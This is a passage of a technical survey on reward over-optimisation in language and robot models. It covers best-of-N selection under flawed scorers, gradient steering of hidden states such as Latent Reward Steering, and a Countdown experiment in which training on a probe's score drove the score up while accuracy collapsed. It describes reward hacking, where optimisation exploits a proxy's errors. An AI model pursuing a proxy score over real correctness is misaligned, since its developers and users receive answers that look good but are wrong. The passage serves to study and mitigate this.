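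The 2026 study *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured the effect of training data more precisely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.21, and another tenfold increase raises it to only 3.55. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Both formulas imply that each further improvement needs several times as much data.

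### When the true reward peaks

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study selection methods whose strength depends on a single number, such as N. They prove that as this number grows, the true reward can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose that, from the lowest score to the highest, 50% of samples are wrong, 40% are correct, 9.9% are wrong and 0.1% are correct. Best-of-N accuracy is then 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the curve turns twice, first down and then up. Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem, in which the best-of-N curve can't have more turns than a plot of the true reward against the rank of the score. If that plot rises and then falls, the best-of-N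 curve has at most one peak, and a developer can safely stop increasing N at the first decline.

They also work out which kinds of error cause a decline. Suppose a score equals the true reward plus an error unrelated to it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the answers chosen by best-of-N keep improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, for which large values are more common, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the selected answers eventually become no better than average. They can become worse than average if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. In the opening example, only wrong answers are overrated, so accuracy eventually falls below the 50% of a single sample.

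Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak using samples for which the true reward is known. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the selection strength at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-N, it solves

∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

where r(u) is the average true reward at rank u. For the opening example, the solution is N = 6.06, which rounds to 6.

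In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, a tuned, softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained real proxy models on labels from a larger reward model. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and tuning found the peak. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

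### How often selection fails in practice

Clear declines are uncommon when N is small. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average. All six involved a set of Python programming problems. Only one model clearly improved and then declined, peaking at N = 2 and losing 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others made results worse from the second sample onwards, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

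In this data, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help (AUROC 0.972) almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores (0.983). The reward models that failed on their top-scored answers mostly ranked answers poorly overall, unlike the score in the opening example. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to show much about a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand.

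In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question and found larger declines. They used Llama-3.2-3B to generate the answers and a text reward model trained on human preferences to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

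The same problem affects robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements and chose among them using a physics simulator with errors deliberately added to its predictions. Selection still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75, averaged over 60 cases and three kinds of error. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%.

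Performance declined with more proposals in some groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose because they showed the effect clearly. In one set of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, based on 50 attempts at each setting. A separate analysis is more convincing because it compared different numbers of proposals on the same saved situations. The selection rule rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, but it still chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 proposals and 161 times with 75. The simulator had predicted that each of these was safe, so no rule using only its predictions could have excluded them.

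### A small test on a robot's internal features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper on the programme of the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, directly tested selection by internal features. It used Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in simulation. It applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features. In a small pilot, some of these features were associated with whether the robot succeeded. The experiment then used those features as a reward, choosing the highest-scoring sequence of movements from several candidates.

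The selected movements had a much higher internal reward than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. Choosing movements at random and choosing them by random features each also gave one success in four. The unmodified robot succeeded in all four episodes, and a version using the experimenters' own sampling code succeeded in three.

Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate. One success in four is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%, so the features could be somewhat better or worse than random selection. The difference between one success and three could easily be chance. If the two methods were equally good and had four successes between them, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 24% of the time.

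It is also unclear whether this was over-optimisation. Selecting at random did as badly as selecting with the SAE features, so replacing the robot's usual movements may have done the damage regardless of how the candidates were scored. The features may have tracked which episodes were going well without indicating which movement was better, just as a probe can detect easy questions but be unable to rank their answers. Demonstrating over-optimisation would require varying the number of candidates and showing that success rose before it fell, or that strong selection did worse than random selection.

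### What carries over to hidden-state rewards

The mathematical results about best-of-N depend only on how a score ranks the answers, so they apply to probes exactly as they do to text reward models. These results include the formula for KL divergence, Gui and colleagues' limit on the effect of a flaw, and their result about turns in the curve. The measured values of α and β and the number of candidates at which accuracy peaks do not carry over from text reward models to probes. No experiment has shown that hidden-state rewards follow Gao and colleagues' curves.

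The hidden-state experiments use too few candidates to settle the question. Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT with up to 64, and the small fall in one of its results could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues normally used 20, and Li and Zhu report their main results with 8. If one answer in a thousand were wrong but scored higher than all the others, this would lower accuracy by at most 6 percentage points with 64 candidates, but by up to 40 with 512. With 500 questions in each SWIFT test, a loss of up to 6 points could go unnoticed while accuracy was still rising for other reasons.

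The findings about reward-model size are especially hard to apply to reward models that read hidden states. Gao and colleagues found that small text models were easier to over-optimise. SWIFT has fewer parameters than any of their proxy reward models, but it reads the hidden states of a model with billions of parameters that has already processed the text, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how much information it uses. The findings about training data are also hard to apply, because they came from comparisons between answers, while most correctness probes learn from answers individually labelled right or wrong.

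A direct test would be fairly simple for mathematics. Researchers could sample 1,000 answers per question, score each with a probe and check it against the known solution. If K answers have no tied scores, the one with the jth-lowest score is the highest-scoring answer in a random subset of N with probability C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging correctness with these weights gives the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring of N answers, so the same sample can be used for every N up to K.

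### Choosing fewer candidates or selecting less sharply

The simplest remedy is to limit N, the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit for each combination of reward model and task, and the other half to test it. Averaged over all 65 combinations, accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with 32 candidates. In the six combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, it was 9.2 points higher. The method needs correctness labels from the same task, model and scorer, and it can't rule out failures at values of N larger than those tested.

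A softer rule gives each candidate a chance of selection proportional to exp(λ × score), as LTO does with λ = 1/β. Its accuracy depends on how far the scores of overrated answers exceed those of correct ones. Suppose low-scoring wrong answers in the opening example score 0, correct ones 1 and overrated ones 2. With very many samples, the best λ gives 78% accuracy, compared with 8% for best-of-256 and 93% for best-of-6. If the overrated answers scored only 1.1, the best λ would give 96%, and the accuracy of best-of-N would stay the same.

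Softer selection did about as well as limiting N in Gui and colleagues' tests, with a gain of 9.2 points in the same six combinations. In Khattar and colleagues' robot tests with 75 proposals, the best settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another, but by only 1.3 points under the third. No single setting was best for both safety and completion under every kind of error.

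*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule automatically, selecting more cautiously when extreme scores are common. This requires no correctness labels, but the distribution of scores can't be used to tell whether the high-scoring answers are right. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help (AUROC 0.355). They could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself because the data lacked information that the method requires.

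Another option is to count each sample as a vote for its answer, weighted by its score, so that a single overrated sample can't decide the result. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule alongside best-of-N, with a scorer that reads a model's stored internal computations. In the opening example, about 128 of the 256 samples are correct and only two or three are overrated, so the correct answer would almost certainly win the vote unless the score gave the overrated samples enormous weight. Voting requires answers that can be matched with one another, such as numbers, so it works less well for essays. It also works less well when many samples make the same mistake.

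### Adding a scorer with different errors

A second scorer can correct mistakes that adjusting the first cannot. Suppose two scorers each independently overrate 2% of the wrong answers in the opening example. If each answer receives the lower of its two scores, a wrong answer beats the correct ones only when both scorers overrate it. This happens for only 0.02% of samples, so best-of-256 is right 95% of the time. If both scorers overrate the same answers, accuracy remains at 8%.

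Averaging the scores offers less protection. Suppose each of two scorers gives low-scoring wrong answers 0, correct answers 1 and overrated answers 3. An answer that only one scorer overrates can then average 1.5, which is higher than any correct answer. Almost twice as many samples are overrated as with one scorer, and best-of-256 picks a correct answer less than 1% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found the same difference in text reward models, using 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With best-of-N, over-optimisation did not appear when each answer was given the lowest of its scores, or when disagreement between the reward models lowered its score. Averaging led to over-optimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

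An ensemble of probes may help less, because its members would all read the same hidden states. If a hidden state misrepresents an answer, every probe could make the same mistake. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a similar design to save computation, with several linear scorers on top of one shared text model, but it cites earlier evidence that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately. A probe and a text reward model from another developer are more likely to make different errors, although both may still score the same polished but incorrect solutions too highly.

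Asking the same judge again does not replace using a different scorer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. If the judge accepts most wrong answers more than half the time it checks them, a majority vote over more checks makes a wrong answer more likely to pass.

Yu and colleagues' second scorer measures how unusual an answer is rather than whether it is correct. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's hidden states. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the network trained on, so they subtract the error from the reward. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. Predicting the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead worked much less well, so the content of the reward model's hidden states seems to matter.

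Part of the gain may come from selecting answers in the required format. In Yu and colleagues' example of a successful correction, the rejected answer was wrong and also lacked the required final line. Their highest accuracy on MATH-500 was only 13.6%, but Guo and colleagues measured 39.0% for single answers by Llama-3.2-3B on problems from the same collection. Many of Yu and colleagues' answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of their format. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. On BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512, adding the reward model's score to the prediction error halved accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%.

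## Following the reward's gradient during generation: Latent Reward Steering

Latent Reward Steering (LRS) edits a model's hidden states as it writes, moving them in a direction that raises their score from a trained reward model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, tested LRS on two reasoning models and six sets of questions. Both models improved on all six sets, but only with a gate that left most tokens unedited. Without the gate, steering barely improved the larger model on the five smaller sets.

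### Earlier gradient steering

The gradient of a score gives how fast the score changes as each input number increases, and a small step along it raises the score more than an equally small step in any other direction. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used gradients to control the topic and tone of GPT-2, an early language model. For tone, they trained a one-layer classifier on averaged hidden states. Before each new token, they altered the model's stored activations for the earlier text in 3 to 10 steps that raised the classifier's score. They warned that unchecked steps soon lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they also penalised the KL divergence between the edited and original predictions of the next token.

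*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the classifier with a value function, a small network that uses the last layer's hidden state h to predict how a text reward model will rate the finished response. The method, RE-Control, adds a correction u to h, starting from zero and repeating u ← u + α∇V(h + u), where α is the step size and ∇V is the gradient of the predicted reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-7B's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses 75.6% of the time with RE-Control and 57.6% without it. When the step size was too large, the reward fell and the text's coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero. A successor, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), keeps the same network and editing rule but also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

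### One steering step

LRS edits a compressed version of the hidden state, which Li and colleagues call the latent state. It consists of the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE has only 10 features for Open-Reasoner-7B and 5 for Open-Reasoner-1.5B, whereas SAEs often have thousands.

To train the reward model, Li and colleagues encoded every token of the language model's solutions and labelled each token by whether its solution was correct. The reward model is a two-layer Transformer, whose dimensions imply about 400,000 parameters, that learns to predict this label from the features of all the tokens so far.

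While the model is writing, LRS takes K steps of length α:

z_0 = encode(h)

z_(k+1) = z_k + α g_k / ‖g_k‖

h′ = h + (z_K − z_0) W.

Here g_k is the gradient of the reward at z_k, ‖g_k‖ is its length, and W is the decoder matrix, which has one hidden-state direction for each feature. In practice K ranged from 1 to 4 and α from 0.1 to 1.4.

A small example has two features with values z_0 = (0.2, 0.5) and replaces the Transformer with a simple reward, R = σ(3z₁ − 4z₂ + 1). The raw score is −0.4, so R = 0.40. The gradient points along (3, −4), which has length 5, so a step of length α = 0.3 adds (0.18, −0.24). The table shows three steps.

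| Steps | First feature | Second feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.74 | −0.22 | 0.98 |

After K = 2 steps, the difference to decode is (0.36, −0.48). If the hidden state has three numbers and the features' directions are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), LRS adds (0.36, −0.48, 1.20) to the hidden state. A third step would raise the reward further but also make the second feature negative, a value that most SAE encoders can't produce.

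The method decodes only the difference and adds it to the hidden state, which preserves everything the SAE misses. Ten features can't describe a hidden state of several thousand numbers, so decoding the whole list would replace the state with a crude copy.

Because LRS divides the gradient by its length, every step has the same length. This is a drawback when the reward is almost flat. The gradient is least informative there, but LRS still moves the state as far as it does when the reward is steep.

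LRS's edits also affect more of the model's later computation than RE-Control's. RE-Control edits the last layer, so each edit directly affects only the choice of the next token. LRS edits layer 20 of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the layers above process the edited state. Later tokens can also draw on that state through attention, so the effects of many edits can accumulate.

### The gate and the six test sets

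The gate usually allows steering if the reward is below 0.9 or if the model's probability for its most likely token at the previous step was below 0.72. The second condition can trigger steering even when the reward model rates the state highly.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Best prompt" is the better of two prompting methods, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other giving five worked examples. AMC is an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains science questions with four options, and IneqMath contains inequality problems.

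| Test set (questions) | 7B plain | 7B best prompt | 7B LRS, no gate | 7B LRS, gate | 1.5B plain | 1.5B best prompt | 1.5B LRS, no gate | 1.5B LRS, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 79.4 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
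| GPQA Diamond (198) | 32.3 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 22.7 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 50.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| IneqMath (100) | 46.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |

Several of these gains amount to only a few questions. Ten points on AIME is three questions. On AMC, the larger model's score rose from 20 correct answers to 24 with the gate, but fell to 18 without it. Prompting with five worked examples did better, with 26 correct.

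The five smaller sets together give firmer evidence. Of their 398 questions, the larger model answered 140 correctly without steering, 142 with ungated steering and 178 with gated steering. Li and colleagues report that gated steering changed 17.3% of the answers from wrong to correct and 7.8% from correct to wrong, which is 69 and 31 questions respectively. If steering were equally likely to help or harm when it changed whether an answer was correct, a split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 tries.

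That calculation assumes the settings were fixed in advance. Li and colleagues used five different combinations of K and α for the larger model's six test sets. On AIME 2024 they also measured accuracy at several steering strengths, and it peaked at moderate strength. If test accuracy influenced the choice of settings, the gains are overstated. Suppose steering only reshuffled which AIME questions the model got right, so that every run had a one-in-six chance on each question. A single run would get at least 8 of the 30 right 11% of the time, but the best of ten independent runs would do so 70% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would make such lucky runs rarer. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings on separate validation data.

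Some of the improvement may also come from steering making more answers readable to the grader. Without steering, the smaller model scored 18.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers probably contained no valid choice. In one IneqMath example, the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model never chose an option, but the steered one did.

Steering increased the average time per problem from 115 to 156 seconds, a 1.35-fold slowdown. Outputs averaged 2,595 tokens without steering and 2,596 with it, so the gains don't come from longer reasoning. Sampling a second complete answer would take more computation than LRS does, though two samples can run in parallel.

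The main results don't compare LRS with best-of-N using the same reward model, or with random steps of the same length. Both the steered and unsteered models always chose the most likely token, and even a tiny edit can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the solution. Many of the 100 changed outcomes might therefore have changed under any disturbance. Random steps would be an especially informative comparison because they would show how unevenly the changes split between solutions that became correct and those that became incorrect without the reward model.

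### Changes in the reasoning

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o look for five reasoning behaviours in the matched solutions. The share of solutions in which the model corrected course was 20 percentage points higher with steering. The share in which it checked its solution and the share in which it used the problem's constraints to rule out possibilities were each about 10 points higher.

In one AIME 2025 problem, nine players each choose one of three flavours. Every flavour is chosen, and more players choose chocolate than vanilla and more choose vanilla than strawberry. The answer is the remainder when the number of possible assignments is divided by 1,000. The players can split 6–2–1, 5–3–1 or 4–3–2. The unsteered model misread the constraints, rejected the first and last splits, and answered 504. The steered model counted all three, obtained 2,016 and correctly answered 16.

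In an IneqMath problem, the steered model chose the correct option with an invalid proof. It showed that three numbers add up to 3 and concluded that the cube root of each is at most 1, but one of the numbers can be 1.7. Labels based on final answers can't penalise an invalid proof that reaches the correct answer.

The examples also raise doubts about how closely the edits fit each problem. In all five cases that Li and colleagues present, the feature they associate with algebraic steps was among the most strongly increased. Yet one case is a chemistry question about why two compounds are hard to separate, which involves no algebra. The feature's name may be misleading, or the gradient may point in a similar direction wherever it is applied. If the directions are similar, adding one fixed vector might work almost as well.

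RE-Control provides some evidence that recomputing the direction at each token works better than keeping it fixed. With Vicuna-7B, it won 75.6% of comparisons, while a fixed direction from a linear probe won 64.3%. Adding a probe's direction to hidden states did not change accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, so a fixed direction may sometimes have no effect.

### Why gradients are riskier than selection

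Unlike selection, a gradient step can produce a hidden state of a kind that neither the scorer nor the later layers were trained on. The scorer may then overrate that state, or the later layers may turn it into poor text even if the scorer's gradient pointed in the right direction.

Dathathri and colleagues directly compared selecting with steering. The table gives the percentage of texts that human raters judged to have the requested tone or topic, and the texts' average fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

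| Method | Right tone | Fluency | Right topic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 19.3 | 3.54 | 11.1 | 3.60 |
| Best of several samples | 41.5 | 3.65 | 15.8 | 3.68 |
| Gradient steering, one sample | 39.6 | 2.79 | 46.9 | 3.39 |
| Gradient steering, best of several | 73.7 | 3.29 | 51.7 | 3.52 |

For tone, selecting among samples worked about as well as steering a single sample, but steering made the text much less fluent. For topic, steering was far more successful because GPT-2 rarely wrote about the requested topic, so selection had few good samples to choose from. The main argument for accepting the risk of steering is that it can help when every ordinary sample would be wrong.

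Image and video generators give clearer examples of how following a reward's gradient can go wrong. According to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), it adds fine noise to an image, which raises the score without improving the picture. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a frozen latent reward model began to produce blurred videos around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. In a second run, which also trained the generator to imitate real videos, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Errors in the frozen scorer can mislead both training, which changes the weights, and steering, which changes a single activation.

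For language models, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's natural activations for these questions lie near a curved surface. Moving an activation in a straight line took it off the surface and produced unnatural output probabilities, while moving it along the surface kept the probabilities close to normal. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the further steering moves an activation from its usual region, the less reliably the remaining layers can use it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) proposes training a separate network on ordinary activations and using it to keep steered ones realistic. None of these methods makes the reward more accurate, so a state can look normal and still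 lead to a wrong answer.

### How much protection ten features provide

Restricting edits to ten features prevents a common exploit, in which thousands of barely noticeable changes add up to a large increase in the score. Suppose a linear scorer reads 4,096 numbers with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each number by 0.02, in the direction matching the sign of its weight, raises the raw score by 4.1. The same change to ten inputs raises it by only 0.01. A ten-input scorer can have larger weights, but it has only ten changes to add up. LRS also can't add arbitrary noise to the hidden state, because every edit is a combination of ten fixed directions.

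However, the edits are large within that small space. On MATH-500, the highest recorded values of the ten features ranged from 0.218 to 0.582, and raising all ten from zero to those values would be an edit of length 1.31. The average edit on AIME, AMC and IneqMath had a length of 1.24. A typical edit must therefore push at least one feature beyond its recorded range, unless feature values can be negative or run much higher on those problems. The effect on the hidden state could still be modest, since it depends on the decoder's scale and the size of the state.

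The reward model can't easily detect such oversized values because it first rescales the features to a standard average and spread, so it responds mainly to their relative sizes. An edit that is too large for the later layers can therefore still receive a high reward.

The gate limits damage by reducing the number of edits. On those same problems, it left 72.1% of tokens unchanged but still edited an average of 725 tokens per problem. The average was 526 when the final answer was correct and 924 when it was wrong. The gate may be responding to solutions that are already going badly, or frequent steering may be causing some of the errors. These averages can't separate the two explanations.

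### Trained on sequences, used on single states

Li and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the reward model's training and its use in LRS. In training, the model receives all the features from the start of the reasoning up to the current token, but during steering it receives only the current token's features, which saves time.

The reward model processes this single token as if it were the first token of a solution. In training, the model received a sequence of length one only at the start of the reasoning, when the features could reveal little about whether the answer would be correct. During steering, it scores tokens from the middle and end in the same way, without the context that would show whether a calculation is new, repeated or mistaken.

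The scores show signs of this problem, as they are far too high to read as probabilities of success. The gate leaves a token alone only if its reward is at least 0.9, so at least 72.1% of the tokens on AIME, AMC and IneqMath scored that high. Yet the steered model answered only 100 of the 200 problems correctly. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss after up to 30 passes through the data could add to the overconfidence, because it can favour a reward model that has memorised its examples.

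Li and colleagues show that correct solutions generally receive higher rewards than incorrect ones, but they compare solutions across different questions, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the questions are. The gap was smaller on IneqMath than on the competition problems, although the larger model improved most on IneqMath.

A scorer can rank answers to the same question well and still have a misleading gradient. For example, if a model checks its work mainly when it is struggling, checking will be more common in solutions that fail. A scorer trained on those solutions could learn to give low reward to states associated with checking. It would rank many solutions correctly, but following its gradient would steer the model away from checking, even though checking might have corrected some of the failed solutions. Checking increased under LRS, which suggests that this failure did not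 dominate.

### Optimising the model's own confidence

Latent Thought Policy Optimization, which Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses the model's confidence as its reward and needs no trained scorer. It appends a few placeholder tokens to the question and adjusts their input vectors before the model starts its answer. At each placeholder, the reward is

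C = −(1/k) Σ log P(v),

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens v. The total reward is the average of C over the placeholders. With k = 3, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1, so the more confident prediction scores higher. But the formula can also reward extreme uncertainty. If 100,000 tokens were all equally likely, C would be 11.5.

At each step, the method adds random noise to the vectors, measures the reward and moves the vectors towards the noise in proportion to that reward. With Ye and colleagues' published settings, these moves are tiny. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the noise initially changes each number in the vectors by about 10, while a reward of 5 moves it by about 0.005. The method keeps the vectors with the highest reward found in up to 20 steps. In practice, this is therefore close to best-of-20 selection, except that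 the candidates are random vectors that no text would produce.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.4% on five mathematics sets without the method and 48.7% with it, but adding the placeholders without optimising them already gave 45.9%. With the same settings for all five sets, optimisation gave 46.8%. This was higher than the average for unoptimised placeholders only because of one extra correct answer on each of the two 30-question AIME sets. On the three larger sets, optimisation did slightly worse.

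Ye and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step along the gradient of confidence increases the chance of a correct answer only if the angle between that gradient and the gradient of correctness is less than 90 degrees. The same condition applies to LRS, with the learned reward in place of confidence. In one of their failures, the question asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The correct answer, 2,220, had a reward of 4.781. The method chose 120, which contains a 1, because its reward was higher, at 6.375.

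## One probe as selector, steering direction and training reward: the Countdown experiment

The same correctness probe can be a good selector, a useless steering direction and a harmful training reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tested all three uses on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with an exact checker. Training a model with the probe as its reward raised the average probe score to 0.99 while accuracy fell by more than half. The work is a Stanford course project. Some of its tests used small samples, and it trained only one small model on the probe's reward.

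### The puzzle, the checker and the probe

In Countdown, the model receives three or four whole numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. With the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program returns 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable expression.

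Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that another developer had fine-tuned on Countdown, then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the checker's score as the reward. Accuracy on a 50-question test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

The model writes its reasoning, an end-of-reasoning marker, and then its answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the layer-16 hidden state at that marker, and it predicts whether the answer will be correct. On 406 questions used in neither the probe's training nor the reinforcement learning, its AUROC was 0.904 for the fine-tuned model and 0.980 for the model trained with the checker.

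Question difficulty explains only part of this, because the average AUROC within a single question was also high, at 0.882 before reinforcement learning and 0.927 after. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often found an expression, so the probe may be detecting whether the search succeeded. A probe on random tokens from the same reasoning reached only 0.562.

### Choosing answers and abstaining

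Best-of-16 selection with the probe raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling one answer at a time and stopping once the probe's score reached 0.95 did about as well (67.5%) and needed only 6.3 samples on average. When the system answered only if the score was at least 0.86, it answered about half the time and was right in 98.0% of those cases. Abstaining is easier than selecting, because a probe can do it partly by detecting hard questions.

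Better selection could probably have solved more questions. Yeung and Ramaswamy give a figure of 83.0% for 16 samples, which seems to count a question as solved if any sample is correct. If so, the probe achieved 43% of the possible gain. One reason it didn't achieve more may be that its prediction was for the model's first answer, while the checker normally graded the last. The model often gave more answers after its first because the evaluation code handled the end of the text incorrectly.

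A second probe read the start of each answer. Using it to choose among the answers within each output raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% that a perfect choice would give. In the 490 outputs where the first answer was right and the last was wrong, the probe's average score fell from 0.856 on the first to 0.154 on the last. The score therefore tracked the current answer and showed no lasting trace of the earlier correct one.

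Selection also worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the probe's AUROC was 0.974 and best-of-16 added 8.6 percentage points. Countdown is useful for studying the probe because the checker can identify exactly when the probe is wrong. The checker also makes the probe unnecessary for selecting answers, since it can find a correct one whenever one exists.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor steering direction

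Yeung and Ramaswamy next added the probe's direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. The added vector was α times as long as an average hidden state. They compared it with a random vector of the same length on 97 partly written solutions. Accuracy was 57.7% without steering. Compared with the random vector, the probe's direction gave accuracy 7.2 points lower at α = 0.5, 2.1 points higher at α = 1 and 3.1 points lower at α = 2. These results give no sign that the direction helps, but each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

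One explanation is geometric. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state contains a correctness signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But correct and incorrect answers differ, on average, only in the first coordinate. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by only 0.71 and also changes the second.

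Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect using the family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, Σ describes how the coordinates vary together within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, as the best probe does in the example. A very large λ leaves just the difference in averages. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

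A probe's accuracy does not determine how well it steers. In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. But steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

Using the difference in averages doesn't solve the problem for correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried it along with six other ways of choosing a direction, including gradients and trained adapters, but none consistently improved success on new questions. One adapter raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks.

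Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with difference-in-means directions and corrected no wrong trivia answers at any of six strengths. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the edit was unsuitable. The second explanation seems plausible, because they edited one layer at one token, and even random changes would normally correct an occasional answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also found no difference between steering with random directions and steering with one that predicts whether a mistake will carry over into later reasoning.

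Steering a model towards correctness can make it less accurate. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, steered a model that writes programs by repeatedly revising them. Without steering, 43.3% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 42.9% on average for random directions, 38.8% for the direction associated with passing and 29.8% for the opposite direction. They suggest that a general direction for correctness is too coarse to repair a program, because one program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm. Countdown presents the same difficulty because every puzzle needs its own expression. Steering at the end of the reasoning also leaves earlier mistakes in place, and the model may copy them into its answer.

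### Training on the probe's score

For the training experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the checker's score with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples a group of G solutions to each question and gives solution i the advantage

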